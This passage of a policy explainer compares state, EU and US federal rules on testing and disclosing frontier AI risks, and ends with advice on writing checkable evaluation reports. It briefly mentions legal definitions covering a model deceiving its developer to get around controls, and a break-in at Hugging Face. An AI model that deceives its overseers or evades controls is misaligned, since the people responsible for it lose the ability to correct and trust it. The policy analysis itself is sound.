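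The cyber item covers only what a model does without human oversight, so it leaves out much of what exploit tests measure, such as finding flaws for a human hacker. People made the important decisions in the GTG-1002 campaign, so a developer could argue that even this campaign fell outside the definition. Persuasion counts only when it amounts to a crime, such as theft by false pretenses, so an election influence campaign would not qualify.

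In other respects, state law's definition is broader than the companies' own. It covers an attack that kills 60 people, while a testing policy that used OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties, would have no threshold for such an attack.

The definition also sets a baseline by excluding the risk from information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot rely on this exception by showing that rival AI models give the same answers, the kind of comparison Reflection AI made for Beam.

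### What developers must do under state law

The duty to test is indirect. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, checks whether its models have reached them and uses outside evaluators. New York's law requires it to do so "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't include. The developer must then follow its framework or risk a penalty. A company that skipped a trial with human participants would be breaking the law only if it had promised one in its framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

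The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, including their results and how far outsiders were involved. It can do this in an ordinary system card. Developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses.

Some information goes only to the government. Large developers in California send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Through them, the office could learn of a danger months before a model is released and the public report on it comes out.

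The incident rules cover much less than their name suggests. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. As far as is known, the July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it met the fourth description.

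Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Because the audit concerns compliance, an auditor could approve a developer that had faithfully carried out a poor test.

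### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose AI to models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million.

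All four subjects of the 2023 reporting clause still appear in Recital 110 of the Act, which explains the law but doesn't create duties. It mentions lower barriers to entry for weapons, the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, tool use, and models "making copies of themselves". The Code of Practice is more specific about which dangers to assess, listing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

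Companies can choose whether to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The Code is intended as a guide to showing compliance, but under its own terms, following it does not conclusively prove compliance. In its *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, summarises the safety chapter as a duty to identify, assess, mitigate and report risks throughout a model's life.

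A signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to check a success rate, but they may reveal that the model was refusing to answer or that the grader was marking nonsense as correct. The public may see only a shortened version, or none if the company considers publication unnecessary for managing the risk.

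### The US order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directed federal agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it. They can also help choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early to improve their defences.

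The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to these partners. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes this as access before "broader release", but the public release may come even later. If the partners had the model for two months before the public, the government's access could begin three months before the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only two days.

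A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A month is long enough for a test like Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra's median attack took less than two days. It would be too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's, but the order does not cover biology.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4 that, according to a White House official, the framework was complete and talks on the next steps had begun. No company has to take part, and the order expressly rules out using the relevant section to create a licensing requirement. Refusing may still be awkward, because companies have reason to stay on good terms with the government. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*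 reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

### What changed after the 2023 clause

Under the 2023 clause, companies had to send the federal government the results of any tests they ran on the four subjects. No federal rule now requires this. The June order asks companies for voluntary access to test one of the four. Those tests are classified, so outside researchers may never see the results.

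American law also no longer covers specialised biology models. The 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for such models. The states' threshold is 10^26 operations, and it applies only to models trained on broad data. ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, would have exceeded the order's threshold but is far below the states'.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines how the biological model ESM3 could contribute to biological harm. It concludes that ESM3's developer should have to assess and reduce such risks, but finds the Act ambiguous on whether the developer must do so. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now*, published by Tech Policy Press, attributes this uncertainty to the AI Office's guidelines,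 which define general-purpose AI in a way that may exclude biological models even though the Act reflects concern about them.

The newer laws mostly improve public disclosure and enforcement. The proposed federal reporting system would have kept companies' answers confidential, but California requires summaries that anyone can read. The newer laws also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and the risks of using a model inside the company. California protects employees who assess these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. This helps enforce the testing rules, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company left out an unfavourable result.

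### Proposals before Congress

The FRONTIER Act would create national rules for advanced AI. Its main authors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill was introduced on July 23. It would require model reports, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Under the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

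The main dispute is over state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and she may go ahead without him. The current Congress ends in early January, so the bill will probably need to start again under the new Democratic majorities. It would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. His administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, so he is unlikely to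 support Trahan's version.

Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, according to an October Politico report relayed by CNA. The bill would require developers to test their frontier models, disclose the findings and have the models examined by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The draft would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft.

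Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not cover the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it.

### What a useful report contains

A company can comply with these laws and still publish a report that nobody can check. The entries below, for an invented trial of a harmless laboratory task, show how a few details let readers check a report.

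| Item | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Biological misuse | A novice working alone who needs help when laboratory work fails |
| Model version | The product's name | The release version of October 3, with safeguards off |
| Elicitation | Extensive testing | Four hours of training for each participant, web search on, no usage limit |
| Baseline | Existing resources | The same task with the internet but no AI |
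| Result | Modest uplift | 30 of 100 people succeeded with AI and 18 of 100 without it: a difference of 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 24 |
| What the company withheld | Nothing stated | The task instructions, because they could guide an attacker; an outside evaluator has read them |

Reporting the interval, rather than just "modest uplift", lets readers disagree with the company. If the company had set its threshold at an uplift of 15 points, it might announce that the model fell short. But the interval extends well past 15, so the trial did not rule out an effect above the threshold, and a reader could reasonably ask for more participants.

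The elicitation entry should also list what the testers did not try, such as training the model on similar tasks. A good report includes the threshold, when the company set it, and the decision that followed. It should cover failed and abandoned tests too, since a company that runs five trials and publishes only the most reassuring one can mislead readers even if it describes that trial accurately.

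### Publishing without helping attackers

Some test details are dangerous to publish. A full account of a biology test might show which step most novices fail and which advice gets them past it. A transcript of a successful cyberattack might contain a working exploit. California therefore lets companies redact documents to protect public safety, national security, their own cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

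Publishing test details stays hazardous for longer in biology than in software. Once developers have repaired a software flaw and users have installed the fix, a company can publish the exploit with much less risk, and other researchers can then check its claim. Cyber reports should therefore give a date for releasing the withheld details. Nobody can patch a dangerous pathogen, so some biological details may have to stay secret permanently.

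A company that withholds every question can hide that a test was too easy, as well as keep questions that would be dangerous to publish out of public view. The exception for trade secrets also lets companies withhold information for reasons unrelated to safety. SB 53 does not require companies to send the unredacted documents to a regulator. Illinois partly addresses this by giving the auditor access to them.

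Companies can safely publish most of what readers need, including the number of tasks, the success rates, the token budget and the baseline, because these details give an attacker little practical help. They can reserve the tasks and transcripts for auditors and government testers, and add a few harmless examples to the public report. Attackers might use a high score to choose a model, but they could also find a capable one by trying several. Customers and regulators have no comparable way to learn that a model has become dangerous.

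### Evidence on how well disclosure works

Published results from biological tests are hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, attributes this to differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats. The choice of baseline alone can make one of two equally helpful models look more dangerous. Suppose 10 percent of novices complete a task with textbooks, 18 percent with the internet, and 30 percent with the internet and either model. A company that uses textbooks as the baseline would report that its model triples the success rate, while a company that uses the internet would report a rise of two thirds.

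GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. This would let readers see where trials differ, though it would not make them equivalent. GovAI also finds that companies give less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, in which selected users get a model with fewer restrictions, and that regulators can see little of how companies respond to worrying results. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June, reports that there is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

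It is too early to tell how well California's law works, because the state's annual summaries of incident reports are not due to start until January 2027. Before the law took effect, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. The quarterly summaries give officials some information, but the companies write those too. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for companies with revenues above $500 million.

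The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more hopeful. Its November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends the law as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs to be better able to evaluate and to have enough information about serious incidents. The report explains how to implement the law but does not measure its effects. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the reports, which gives them inside knowledge but also an interest in the outcome.

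Developers may disclose very little where the law doesn't require it. The Indian Express reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Only 31, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those results were available by launch. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities.

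The count included results on toxicity and privacy, so the share with dangerous-capability tests was probably lower. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. The companies may have run tests privately, and the percentage counts old and minor models the same as leading ones. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, several of which published system cards before any law required them. Counting only frontier models, using the same method in both countries, and repeating the count after the state laws take effect would provide better evidence of whether those laws increase disclosure.
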